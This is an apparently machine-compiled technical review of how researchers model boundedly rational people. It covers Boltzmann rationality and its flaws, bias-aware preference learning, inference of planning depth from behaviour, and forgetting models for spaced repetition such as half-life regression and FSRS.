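The two prizes could also be in a maze, each ten steps from the entrance. In the easy version, a straight corridor leads to each prize. In the hard version, the route to the better prize passes a dozen turnings that lead to dead ends. The prizes and distances are the same in both versions, so the formula gives a 95% chance of choosing the better prize in each. But in the hard version, a person may try a few turnings, give up and take the prize worth 2.

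*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) uses a similar pair of mazes to make this objection. In the Boltzmann formula, the probability of an action depends on its true value, not on how hard that value is to discover. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that a person could follow the formula exactly only if she could estimate the value of every action perfectly, which people with limited time and computation can't do.

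Ortega and Braun's derivation includes a penalty for processing information, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. The penalty depends only on how far her final probabilities are from her prior ones, so it is the same in both mazes. A modeller could give the hidden prize a low prior probability, such as 1%, and the formula would then give her about a 17% chance of choosing it. But the modeller would have to work out the difficulty of the search separately, because the formula doesn't derive it from the layout of the maze.

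The error also affects what an observer infers. Suppose that people reach the better prize in only 20% of their attempts at the hard maze. An observer who sets *β* at 1 and knows that the other prize is worth 2 will conclude that the better one is worth about 0.6, when it is worth 5. An observer who knows both values and estimates *β* will get about −0.46. A negative *β* describes someone who tends to choose the worse option, which Ortega and Braun call "anti-rational". No positive *β* can explain the behaviour, because it would imply that people reach the better prize more than half the time.

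Jacob and colleagues tested the Boltzmann model on five artificial agents that searched a maze to depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The fitted *β* did not differ significantly between the shallowest and deepest searchers, so it can miss even a twentyfold difference in planning depth. The model predicted 20% of the agents' next moves, compared with 44% for a model that inferred how much computation each agent used. The researchers had built the agents to match the second model, so this comparison is weak evidence about people.

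### Errors that repeat

The office worker looks two steps ahead every day, so she always buys the sandwich, worth 4 to her, although walking to the restaurant would be worth 8. With *β* at 1, the formula gives her a 98% chance of choosing the restaurant each day. It also treats each day's choice as independent of the others, so it predicts five sandwiches in a row only about once in 500 million weeks.

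Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. The usual model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because past choices have no effect on its predictions when the goal is known. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead:

*p*(*π*) ∝ exp(*βJ*(*π*))

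where *J*(*π*) is the total reward that policy *π* can be expected to earn. Good policies start out more probable than bad ones. After four days on route A, the policies that usually take route A have become much more probable, so the model predicts route A for the fifth day.

They tested this on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. In all three kitchens they used, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' moves no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other human players, even though it could learn a player's habits only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

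Laidlaw and Dragan knew the players' goal in advance, and they left open whether the model would also make it easier to infer unknown goals. The model still assumes that people are probably close to optimal. In the hard maze, it could learn from a person's repeated attempts that they miss the better prize, but it could not predict this before the first attempt.

### Letting the parameter vary

Another fix keeps the formula but lets *β* vary. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) replaces the constant with a function of the situation, so a person can be careful in one place and erratic in another. Other researchers have varied *β* with the rater's expertise or the type of feedback. A lower *β* in the hard maze would be an improvement, but it could not bring the predicted chance of finding the better prize below 50%. Lowering *β* only makes the person's predicted choices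 more random, and she may in fact choose wrong quite consistently.

A varying *β* can still be useful for deciding which choices to learn from. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set it separately for each comparison. A language model first estimates the probability *D* that the rater's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, and then

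*β* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*θ* − *D*)))

where *θ* is the threshold at which a label starts to lose much of its influence and *k* sets how sharply it does so. Suppose that three raters fall for a bias and one doesn't. If the biased labels get a *β* of 0.1 and the good one gets 0.9, then at the start of training the three pull the scores one way with a combined strength of 0.3, and the fourth pulls the other way with a strength of 0.9.

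Horter and colleagues tried this on questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A small language model trained on these labels with the usual fixed *β* gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time. With the varying *β*, it was right 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. Other fixed values made almost no difference, as one would expect, since a fixed *β* rescales the scores without changing which answer scores higher.

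The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-*β* version. For the four on which it was close to guessing, the rise was at most one point. Raters' mistakes were clear because these questions had correct answers, but mistakes are often unclear on matters of taste or value. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model discount what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

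### Options that resemble each other

Luce's axiom causes a separate problem when some options are nearly the same. Bobu and colleagues imagine two equally good routes round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The formula gives each a 50% chance. If they add two more routes on the right, almost identical to the one already there, the formula gives each of the four 25%. The chance of going left has halved, although the person's real choice is still between left and right.

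Their correction divides each option's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar options surround it, so that a cluster of near-duplicates counts as roughly one option. They tested it online with 77 people. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of people went left. In a separate group of 37 people, who had three good routes on the right, 41% went left. For that group, the Boltzmann formula predicted 23% and the corrected version predicted 47.5%. The observed 41% is closer to the corrected prediction, but the sample was small.

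This matters for robots that learn from demonstrations, because an arm's possible movements form a continuum in which some regions are much more crowded than others. With the ordinary formula, a robot learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region and too much from one in a sparse region. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a mug, then checked whether the inferred preferences stayed the same when they changed the sample of alternative movements. In two of three tasks, the correction made inferences from a single demonstration more consistent. When they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the correction made the inferences less consistent. They could not say which method was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

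### When random error is good enough

The main argument for Boltzmann rationality is its simplicity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley–Terry model deliberately minimal and recommends reading it as a local approximation to a complicated process. Fitting it is routine logistic regression on differences in reward. The assumed randomness also helps reveal how strongly people prefer one option to another. If they never made mistakes, their choices would show only which option they preferred. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that if an observer assumes only that a person's choices improve with practice until she has little regret, he can generally learn no more than her favourite action in each situation. If he assumes Boltzmann rationality, he can bound the error in the whole inferred reward function.

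The model also tolerates a wrong *β*. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who makes this mistake will still rank all policies in the right order, whereas the assumption of perfect choice tolerates essentially no departure from it. But according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), none of the standard models is robust to a mistake about what actions lead to or how heavily the person discounts the future. An observer makes the first mistake if they don't know that the office worker believes the restaurant is closed.

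For preference learning, the exact shape of the formula may not matter much. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly if its job is to pick the best of several. It can learn to do this if raters choose the better answer at least half the time, and more often as the difference in quality grows. The hard maze breaks this condition because most people in it end up with the worse prize. Any question on which most raters share a bias also breaks it, and collecting more labels of the same kind will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

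The failure can be abrupt. In the experiment by Horter and colleagues, the model with a fixed *β* was almost always wrong after training on three biased labels for each correct one, but it was right 48% of the time when there were equal numbers of each. The labels were simulated, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real raters share a bias so strongly that biased labels outnumber correct ones.

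Some of what the formula treats as error may be disagreement between raters. Sun and colleagues give one derivation in which each rater's judgement is fixed and the only randomness is in which rater sees the question. The fitted score then blends different people's preferences, although no one has decided how much weight each person should get. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, adds that some preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and that no set of scores can reproduce them. It also cites a proof that researchers cannot identify the mixture of preferences in a group of raters by having them compare two answers at a time. Raters would have to rank at least three.

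## How can limited planning be modelled and inferred from behaviour?

A woman at a fork wants the largest total reward. If she goes left, she gets 2 on her first step and nothing after that. If she goes right, she gets nothing on her first two steps and 5 on her third, so right is the better choice. If her planning depth is 2, she counts 2 on the left and 0 on the right, and she goes left. If it is 3, she also counts the 5 and goes right, even though she wants the same things in both cases.

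An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can explain her going left only as a random error that lost her a lot of utility. Since about 2015, some researchers have instead specified planning procedures that would lead a person to go left. They run such a procedure with different preferences and limits, and look for the combination that best reproduces what the person did.

### Seeing less and caring less

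A person who looks only two steps ahead is easy to mistake for an impatient one. If going left gives a payoff of 2 on the first step and going right gives 5 on the third, a depth-2 planner goes left because she doesn't see the 5. A person who discounts exponentially does see it, but she multiplies each payoff by a factor *γ* for every step she has to wait. With *γ* at 0.6, the 5 is worth 5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.8 to her, which is less than 2, so she also goes left.

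The impatient person and the depth-2 planner choose differently once the reward for Right is large enough. If it is 7, the impatient person values it at 2.52 and switches to Right. The depth-2 planner still goes left, and would do so even for a reward of a million, because she gives the third step no weight. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that no discount factor can reproduce a cut-off, because discounted weights shrink with every step but never reach zero, whereas a cut-off sets them to zero from some step onwards.

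People may also discount hyperbolically, meaning that a payoff loses value steeply over the first steps of delay and more gently after that. Suppose a person divides each payoff by one plus the number of steps she has to wait. One step before the fork, she values the 2 at 1 and the 5 at 1.25, so she intends to go right. When she reaches the fork, she values the 2 at 2 and the 5 at 5/3, or about 1.7, so she changes her mind and goes left.

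A depth-3 planner changes her mind in the opposite direction. One step before the fork, the 5 is four steps away and she can't see it, so she intends to go left. At the fork it comes into view and she goes right.

| Planner | Choice when Right pays 5 | Choice when Right pays 7 | Intention one step earlier, when Right pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2 | Left | Left | Left |
| Depth 3 | Right | Right | Left |
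| Exponential discounting, *γ* = 0.6 | Left | Right | Left |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Left | Right | Right |

No two rows are the same, so an experimenter can tell these four people apart by changing the payoffs and asking about their intentions. Someone working from a record of everyday behaviour usually can't do either.

*Inverse reinforcement learning with multiple planning horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) infers a separate discount factor for each person and one reward function that everyone shares. As Kim and colleagues point out, this rescales a plan that still has no end point. Applied to the depth-2 planner, the method would treat her as impatient and wrongly predict that a big enough prize would change her choice. A true cut-off can work well in practice. Kim and colleagues cite a route-prediction system for Google Maps that planned ten steps ahead, moved on and planned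 again, and predicted people's routes at least as well as planning without limit did. Accuracy alone therefore gave little reason to prefer either account of how people choose their routes.

A model that cuts off planning at some depth must assume something about what lies beyond it. The depth-2 planner goes left because she counts everything after the second step as zero. If she has a rough idea that the road on the right leads to something worth more than 2, she will go right without looking further. In the experiments by Keramati and colleagues, people seemed to get such estimates from habit. The depth a modeller infers therefore depends on how good the modeller assumes the person's estimates are for the steps she doesn't examine.

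### Inferring wants and limits together

Bayesian inference can handle a person's wants and limits in the same way. The observer lists possible combinations of the two, gives each a prior probability, works out what someone with that combination would do, and shifts probability towards the combinations that match the person's actual behaviour.

Suppose the observer at the fork knows that Left is worth 2 to the woman, but not whether the prize on the right is worth 1 or 5 to her, or whether she looks two or three steps ahead. He considers the four combinations equally likely. She goes left, which rules out only the combination in which the prize is worth 5 and she looks three steps ahead. The chance that the prize is worth 5 therefore falls from a half to a third, and the chance that she looks only two steps ahead rises from a half to two thirds.

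Now someone moves the prize from the third step to the second, and she goes right. The prize must be worth 5 to her, and since she went left before, her depth must be 2. An observer who had assumed unlimited planning would have decided after the first choice that the prize was worth no more than 2. He would then have had no explanation for the second. (Behaviour doesn't always separate wants from limits this neatly.)

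*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applies this approach to people who have false beliefs or discount hyperbolically. It models a person as a short program that takes preferences, beliefs and a type of discounting as inputs and produces a route through a neighbourhood with several places to eat. In one example, a man walking towards a vegetarian café comes to a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where he started, so he should have gone there if he had wanted a doughnut from the beginning.

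A program that infers preferences from behaviour can explain why a man heads for a café but stops for a doughnut on the way if it models him as preferring the café from a distance and the doughnut when it is a few steps away. He is naive in that he doesn't foresee this change. A sophisticated person with the same weakness would take a longer route to avoid passing the doughnut shop. An observer who ignores time inconsistency would see that detour as a mistake or a preference for longer walks. Similarly, someone who walks to a noodle bar and finds it closed probably likes noodles, but an observer can infer this only by allowing for her not knowing that it was closed.

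Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with those of people who saw the same choices. Like the program, the people explained some choices by temptation or false belief. This shows that the program's inferences seem reasonable to people, but not that they are correct, because the walkers were fictional and had no real preferences or discount rates to infer.

### Planning a little, acting and planning again

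The usual Bayesian observer infers a person's goal by first solving the whole problem for every goal the person might have. This is feasible for a small neighbourhood but not for a large puzzle. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) avoid this step by assuming that the person doesn't solve the whole problem either.

One of their test puzzles is a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then is gone. Their model of a player works as follows:

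1. She has a goal, such as the blue gem.
2. She draws a search budget at random, which is the largest number of positions she will consider before she moves.
3. She searches, mostly following positions that are cheap to reach and seem close to the gem. The search includes some randomness, so she sometimes follows a worse one.
4. When the budget runs out, she walks to the position she considered last.
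5. When she gets there, or if something unexpected happens on the way, she draws a new budget and searches again.

The search budgets follow a distribution in which very short and very long searches are rare. With the settings Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly used, a player considers 38 positions on average before moving. She may then use her only key on the door nearest the blue gem, find a second locked door behind it, and be permanently stuck. If she had searched further, she would have collected two more keys first.

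She estimates how close a gem is by its distance on the grid, ignoring walls and doors. She uses this estimate in place of the steps she doesn't examine. Without it, she would often have no reason to choose one direction over another, because the only reward is the gem at the end.

The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan that a player with that goal might be following. After each of the player's moves, the observer extends only the plans that have run out, gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit the move, and drops those that repeatedly fail to fit. Because the hypothetical players plan a little at a time, the observer can also plan a little at a time.

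In the gem puzzle, this method took an average of 0.86 seconds per move, compared with 154 seconds for ordinary Bayesian IRL. Bayesian IRL hadn't finished its calculations after 250,000 iterations and did no better than guessing among the three gems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore built a stronger baseline that was given in advance the positions the player would visit. After a quarter of the moves, their method ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for the stronger baseline. After three quarters, the baseline was slightly ahead, 80% to 74%.

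They also asked eight people to judge a player's goal at several points in ten recordings, six of which included detours or failures. The method's probabilities correlated with the people's average judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the stronger rival, which assumed Boltzmann rationality. In one recording, the player passes a key, then goes back for it. People concluded from this that she wanted the gem behind two doors. The Boltzmann observer treated the return as noise, because a random slip can easily undo an earlier step, and continued to assign a different gem a higher probability.

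Most of the players in the accuracy tests were programs, and the imperfect ones followed the same model as the observer's imagined players. With five human players, the method still ranked the correct goal first in 79% of cases in the gem puzzle and 73% in a puzzle where they stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. It did worse with programs that stopped planning much sooner than the observer assumed. When these programs considered only 8 positions on average, accuracy in the gem puzzle fell from 73% to 53%, partly because the goals of such erratic players are hard to infer under any model.

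Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the distribution of budgets by hand. Their tests compared inferred goals with true goals, but did not compare the inferred plans with how far the five people had thought ahead. The method could therefore infer people's goals correctly but misjudge how they planned.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended the same model of short-sighted planning to include two other kinds of mistake. A player may briefly pursue a garbled version of her goal, such as stacking "paer" when she means "pear". She may also make an error in carrying out a sound plan, for example by dropping a block in the wrong place. At each step, there is a small probability that the goal becomes garbled or is corrected, and another small probability that the player fails to carry out the intended action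 correctly.

How long a mistake lasts helps to distinguish a slip from a failure to plan. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys could have made a slip. If she gets as far as the bus stop first, she probably failed to plan.

Alanqary and colleagues designed sixteen recordings of the gem puzzle to contain particular kinds of mistake. They showed them to twenty people online and analysed the responses of eighteen. In one recording, the player spends a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and can then never reach it. At that moment, both the participants and the model inferred that she wanted the red gem. A Boltzmann observer's inference shifted towards the yellow gem instead, because it was now the only one she could reach without a key.

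Across all sixteen recordings, the full model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with people's judgements, and matched them better than versions of the model that left out one kind of mistake. But on the recordings that contained only slips, the full model did slightly worse than models that allowed only for slips, including the Boltzmann model. The researchers also chose each model's settings to maximise its agreement with these same people, though the full model still did better than the others under most of the other settings they tried.

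These results are about how people explain mistakes, which may differ from how they make them. If observers commonly believe that others plan a few steps and then replan, the model's explanations will match theirs whether or not the belief is true. The researchers wrote the moves themselves, so there was no real player's planning depth to compare against.

### Why one search can serve for every budget

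Jacob and colleagues infer the budget itself. In their latent inference budget model, a person draws a budget *d* each time she acts, and the probability that she takes action *a* in situation *s* is

*P*(*a* | *s*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*(*d*) · *π<sub>d</sub>*(*a* | *s*)

where *p<sub>i</sub>*(*d*) is the probability that person *i* spends budget *d*, and *π<sub>d</sub>*(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* after that much computation. The method adjusts the reward function and each person's distribution of budgets until the recorded actions are as probable as possible.

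If the woman at the fork goes left on seven days out of ten, the model can explain this by giving her a planning budget of one or two steps on those days and three or more on the other three. Her choices at this fork don't distinguish a budget of one step from a budget of two, because both lead her left.

Jacob and colleagues avoid running a separate search for every possible budget in the sum by using anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still return an answer. Each stage builds on the one before, so a search to depth 3 at the fork passes through depths 1 and 2, where the answer is Left, before it gets to Right. An observer who records the answer at every stage gets all three from a single search to depth 3. For budgets from 1 to 20, if each stage takes one unit of work, separate searches would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 units, while a single search takes 20.

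In the maze test with artificial agents, this method predicted 44% of moves, while the Boltzmann model predicted 20%. Models that assumed the same fixed depth for every agent did worse, predicting 5% of moves with no search and 16% with twenty steps. The method also recovered the agents' true budgets almost exactly.

Even so, the method mispredicted more than half of the agents' moves. Jacob and colleagues attribute the errors to its estimates of how much the agents valued each exit, so it apparently inferred the agents' planning limits better than their preferences. The agents also chose with some randomness, which no model could have predicted.

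Their second test used records of people playing a colour game, covering 948 games and nearly 47,000 descriptions. A speaker sees three colour patches and describes one, and a listener has to guess which. The budget is how many rounds of reasoning the players do about each other. A speaker who does no such reasoning calls a purple patch "purple". A speaker who thinks one round ahead notices two purple patches and calls the bluer one "blue" so that the listener won't choose the wrong one.

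Modelling the budget made almost no difference to how often the method identified the patch. With players grouped by skill, it was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the figures were 82.7% and 83.5%. A listener who took every description literally already scored 83.3%, which left little for either version to explain.

The inferred budgets were more informative. Speakers seemed to reason about the listener only in the hardest rounds, and the weakest players never seemed to. But the researchers measured skill by how often a pair of players won these same games, so skill isn't an independent check on the budgets.

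In chess, the budget is the number of positions that a search program examines before it picks a move. The budget differs from planning depth because a program can examine the same number of positions along a few long lines or many short ones. Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about six million human moves to judge positions and suggest likely moves, then fitted budgets to about 75,000 other moves. The network alone predicted 42.1% of players' moves. Searching 100 positions raised this to 43.6%, and inferring a budget for each group of players raised it to 44.2%. The strongest existing approach, which infers how far players trust their first impressions over the results of their search, reached 43.8%.

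The gains are small, but chess offers some independent evidence about the budgets. The researchers grouped players by rating, by their opponent's rating or by the time they had, and fitted each group separately. Although the fitting used no information about which group was stronger or had longer to think, the inferred budgets rose with player rating, opponent rating and available time.

The amount of time is the most convincing of these, because the rules of each game set it in advance. However, it tests only the order of a few groups, not any one player's budget. Players with more time might also choose better for reasons other than a longer search, and the rival parameter showed a similar but weaker pattern.

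### A depth that changes with the situation

This model gives a person the same distribution of budgets in every situation, unless the researcher groups the situations beforehand. But people seem to adjust how far ahead they look as they go along, so Kim and colleagues let the probability of each budget depend on the situation and learn this dependence from behaviour.

One approach starts from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which trains two programs against each other. The first controls a simulated player. The second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish this player's actions from a person's. It gives higher scores to actions more typical of the person, and these scores serve as the reward function. The simulated player is trained to earn more reward, which makes its actions harder to distinguish from the person's. This cycle repeats thousands of times.

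Kim and colleagues train several simulated players for each person instead of one. The players share a reward function, but each has a different depth. During training, a player of depth *h* is credited for an action with the rewards from the next *h* steps and a learned estimate of all later rewards. The researchers then freeze the players and train a router, a separate program that assigns a weight to each depth in every situation. The router is trained to make the person's recorded actions as probable as possible under the weighted mix of the players' policies.

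They tested the method on recordings of two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed busy roads on foot within 30 seconds, and the planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and scored more points the faster they went, and the planning depths were 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds). The researchers also gave the simulated players a reward or penalty when an episode ended, such as a penalty for a collision, so the method didn't infer what people wanted from their behaviour alone.

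The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's action in episodes held out of training.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited planning (standard adversarial IRL) | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths, set for each situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying people's actions, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

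Most of the improvement for pedestrians came from replacing unlimited planning with a single fixed depth, while about half of the improvement for drivers came from letting the depth vary with the situation. In a stricter comparison, the researchers left the simulated drivers unchanged and varied only the weights. Equal weights gave 68.8% in one training run, the best constant weights gave 69.4%, and the router gave 72.0%.

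In both games, copying people's actions predicted them better than the models that included a reward function. The highway figures are even less impressive because drivers pressed no key 79.4% of the time, so always guessing "no key" would have matched the copying model and beaten every model with a reward function. The gain from 62.9% to 71.8% is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured how drivers think. Models with a reward function can still be useful, since copying people's actions doesn't show what they want.

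It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from depth. A router choosing among four different policies has more freedom than a single policy, even if the four differ in something other than depth. Testing the router with four separately trained policies of the same depth would help settle this.

The mathematics also gives reason to doubt that a player of depth 5 behaves like a person who looks five steps ahead. Kim and colleagues show that if the learned estimate of later rewards were exact, the expected training signal would be the same at every depth, so depth matters in their method only because the estimate is imperfect. It sets how much training relies on rewards that the simulated player has actually received, and after training none of the players searches ahead. Their proof that a cut-off differs from discounting doesn't remove the doubt, because it applies to the weights on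 those rewards.

The depths correspond to sensible differences in behaviour. In one training run, simulated drivers of depth 12 crashed in 87% of episodes when they drove by themselves, and those of depth 24 in 78%, compared with 72% for the human drivers. The deeper drivers braked and changed lanes more. Near a vehicle, deeper pedestrians stood still less often and stepped back or sideways more, though they did so more than real people do.

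### Comparing inferred depth with questionnaires

Kim and colleagues also compared the depths inferred from the games with participants' questionnaire answers to test two predictions.

One hypothesis was that a pedestrian's anxiety would be related to how much their inferred planning depth varied between situations. The depth varied less in more anxious people, with a correlation of −0.30 (p = 0.033). When the researchers controlled for how well people had played, the correlation was −0.23 and no longer statistically significant.

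The result also depends on when they stopped training the router. They chose the stopping point partly because the router then ranked participants consistently across training runs. A router that stopped training earlier was better at predicting pedestrians' actions in new episodes, but the correlation was only −0.08 with that router.

A simulation gives another reason for doubt. The researchers generated artificial behaviour in which each person's mix of depths stayed the same in every situation, then refitted the router. The variation it estimated still had a correlation of −0.24 with anxiety. The link may therefore come from people's overall mix of depths, in which case it is not evidence that anxious people adjust their foresight less.

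The other prediction concerned how impulsiveness relates to the change in planning depth near a vehicle. On average, the inferred depth fell near a vehicle for pedestrians and rose for drivers. In more impulsive people, it seemed to change in the same direction but by more. For drivers, the correlation between impulsiveness and this change was 0.29, and 0.42 after allowing for their scores. For pedestrians, the correlation was too weak to rule out chance.

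The result for drivers is less convincing because the measure is unstable. Estimates of how much each driver changed depth correlated only weakly across separate training runs on the same data, at 0.17 to 0.28 depending on how long the router trained.

Impulsiveness and anxiety are only loosely related to foresight, and many features of a person's driving could correlate with her questionnaire score without measuring how far ahead she looks. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy and propose a more direct test in which they would change how far the same person can look ahead, for example by giving her less time. If the method measures foresight, her inferred depth should fall while the inferred reward function stays the same.

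## How can a system model what a person remembers and notices?

A person who has forgotten a fact, or never read it, often acts like someone who doesn't care about it. In Critch and Krueger's example, a company emails the busy head of a law firm. She misses the last line, where the company says it assumes she wouldn't want it as a client but thought it should check. Her short thank-you therefore looks like a polite refusal, and her assistant has to decide whether it is one.

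How much the assistant should infer from her reply depends on how likely she was to miss the line. Suppose he thinks there is a 90% chance that she wants the client and, because the week is busy, a 30% chance that she stopped reading before the line. If she had read the line and wanted the client, she would have said so. Otherwise, she would have sent a short thank-you. After getting the thank-you, he should still put the chance that she wants the client at 73%. On a quiet day, with only a 2% chance that she stopped early, the same reply should lower his estimate to 15%. A program built on the assumption that she reads everything would put the chance at zero.

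To avoid this mistake, a system has to estimate what a person noticed and how much of it she still remembers. Researchers have the most data on forgetting, because millions of people use apps that test their memory every day.

### Forgetting as a half-life

Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, introduced half-life regression for the language app Duolingo. In this model, the probability that a learner recalls a word is

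*p* = 2<sup>−Δ/*h*</sup>

where Δ is the time since she last practised the word and *h* is its half-life in her memory. If the half-life is 4 days, she has a 50% chance of recalling the word after 4 days and a 25% chance after 8.

Nobody can observe a half-life directly, so the model estimates it from her practice record:

*h* = 2<sup>Θ·*x*</sup>

Here *x* is a list of numbers that includes how often she has seen the word, got it right and got it wrong, along with a marker for the word itself. Θ holds a weight for each number, and Θ·*x* is the weighted sum. Every increase of 1 in this sum doubles the half-life.

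Training adjusts the weights to bring the predicted recall rates close to the actual ones, and the predicted half-lives close to those implied by each practice session. The implied half-life is −Δ/log<sub>2</sub>*p*, where Δ is the time since the last practice and *p* is the share of correct answers. In a sample record for the French word *étant*, the learner gets it right in two of four attempts after 1.7 days, which implies a half-life of 1.7 days. In a later session, she gets it right in one of two attempts after 13.5 days, which implies 13.5 days. These estimates are rough because each depends on a handful of answers. A perfect session implies an infinite half-life, and three of the six sessions in the sample are perfect.

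Settles and Meeder tested half-life regression on two weeks of Duolingo records, covering 12.9 million sessions. Its predicted probabilities of recall were off by 0.128 on average. The Leitner system, which Duolingo was using at the time, lengthens the interval before the next review after a right answer and shortens it after a wrong one. Its predictions were off by 0.235. But learners recalled words about 86% of the time, so a program that always predicted perfect recall would have been off by only about 0.14. Given one word that a learner had recalled and one that she had forgotten, half-life regression rated the recalled word as more likely to be remembered only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

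### What newer forgetting models add

Half-life regression uses only totals, so the order of a learner's answers makes no difference. Someone who failed three times and then succeeded three times gets the same half-life as someone who did the reverse. In *Benchmark of Spaced Repetition Algorithms*, Expertium points out this weakness and adds that the model has no variable for difficulty. Expertium worked on a rival model, FSRS, which the flashcard program Anki uses, and so is not a neutral judge. FSRS estimates how stable a memory is and how difficult the card is, and updates both estimates after every review.

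Since 2023, FSRS has also used a forgetting curve that falls more slowly at long delays. Under half-life regression, a word with a half-life of 4 days has a 0.1% chance of surviving for 40 days without practice. A simple curve of the newer kind is

*p* = (1 + *t*/*s*)<sup>−1</sup>

where *t* is the number of days since the last review and *s* is the stability. If *s* is 4, the chance of recall is again 50% after 4 days, but it is 33% after 8 days and 9% after 40.

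Schill (2026), in *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition*, derives a curve of this kind by assuming that memories fade at different rates and that the observer doesn't know the rate for any given card. The longer a card is remembered, the more likely it is to be one that fades slowly, so recall after a long delay is stronger evidence of a slow rate than recall after a short one. In the simple version above, a success after *t* days raises *s* by *t*. If the half-life starts at 4 days, a success after one day raises it to 5 days, and a success after 8 days raises it to 12. Half-life regression would count the two successes equally. Schill's model also lowers the stability after a failure, and by more if the failure was unexpected.

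Schill compared this model, which has seven fitted weights, with FSRS-7, which has 34, on the review records of Anki users. When both models were tuned to each user, FSRS-7 ranked a remembered card above a forgotten one about 75% of the time, and Schill's model about 74%. Expertium gives 63% for half-life regression on Anki data. The two tests selected and averaged the reviews differently, so comparing their results gives only a rough indication of progress. Other researchers have added the content of the cards to their models. *Memdora* (2026) cites the model KARL, which improved its predictions by using similarities in meaning between cards.

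A model that predicts recall accurately on old records may still produce bad schedules. As Schill points out, existing schedulers set the intervals in those records, so the data cover a narrow range, and a new scheduler has to consider intervals outside it. Expertium describes a neural network that predicted recall more accurately than the versions of FSRS available at the time. But for some users, it predicted that the chance of recalling a card would stop falling, or even rise, as time passed without practice. A scheduler that relied on it might never show them the card again.

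Schill proposes keeping models simple and justifying every term independently of the data. This makes absurd predictions less likely, but a simple model can still be wrong outside the range of its data. Researchers could test for such errors by randomly assigning real learners to different schedulers. Schill notes that nobody has published such a comparison of the leading algorithms, and Schill's own model hasn't been tested this way either.

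### When a good short-term memory looks like fast learning

People can also hold a few items in working memory without learning them lastingly. Working memory is exact but fades quickly, whereas learning from reward is slow but lasts longer. Both improve a person's answers during practice, so an observer can easily mistake one for the other.

Collins and Frank (2012) found a way to separate working memory from slow reward learning. *Reward learning and working memory* describes their task, in which participants learn by trial and error which of three responses earns a reward for each stimulus, such as a picture. The researchers vary how many stimuli a person has to learn at once. This number should have little effect on slow learning about any one picture, but working memory has a small capacity and fills up as more pictures are added.

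Suppose a person's short-term store holds two pictures with their correct responses. Each reward also moves her lasting knowledge of a response a tenth of the remaining way to certainty. If she has only two pictures to learn, she can answer both perfectly after one success with each. If she has six, one success with each leaves two in the store, which she knows perfectly, and four that she has learned a tenth of the way, for an average of 40%. An observer whose model leaves out the store will conclude that she learns at a rate of 100% in the easy task and 40% in the hard one, when her true rate is 10% in both. The observer will also expect her to know both pictures from the easy task perfectly the next day, when the store no longer holds them.

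Experiments show the pattern that such a store would produce. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, 92 people improved with practice, and they improved faster when they had fewer stimuli to learn. The researchers attribute this to working memory, citing earlier models and brain recordings. *Altered monetary loss processing and reinforcement-based learning in individuals with obesity* reports that Collins and Frank best explained their participants' behaviour by combining slow learning with a limited working memory. *Modeling choice and reaction time during arbitrary visuomotor learning* also needed both to explain people's choices, and the combination reproduced their reaction times. This is a useful further check, because a model can fit choices for the wrong reasons. However, the task had only three situations and five possible actions.

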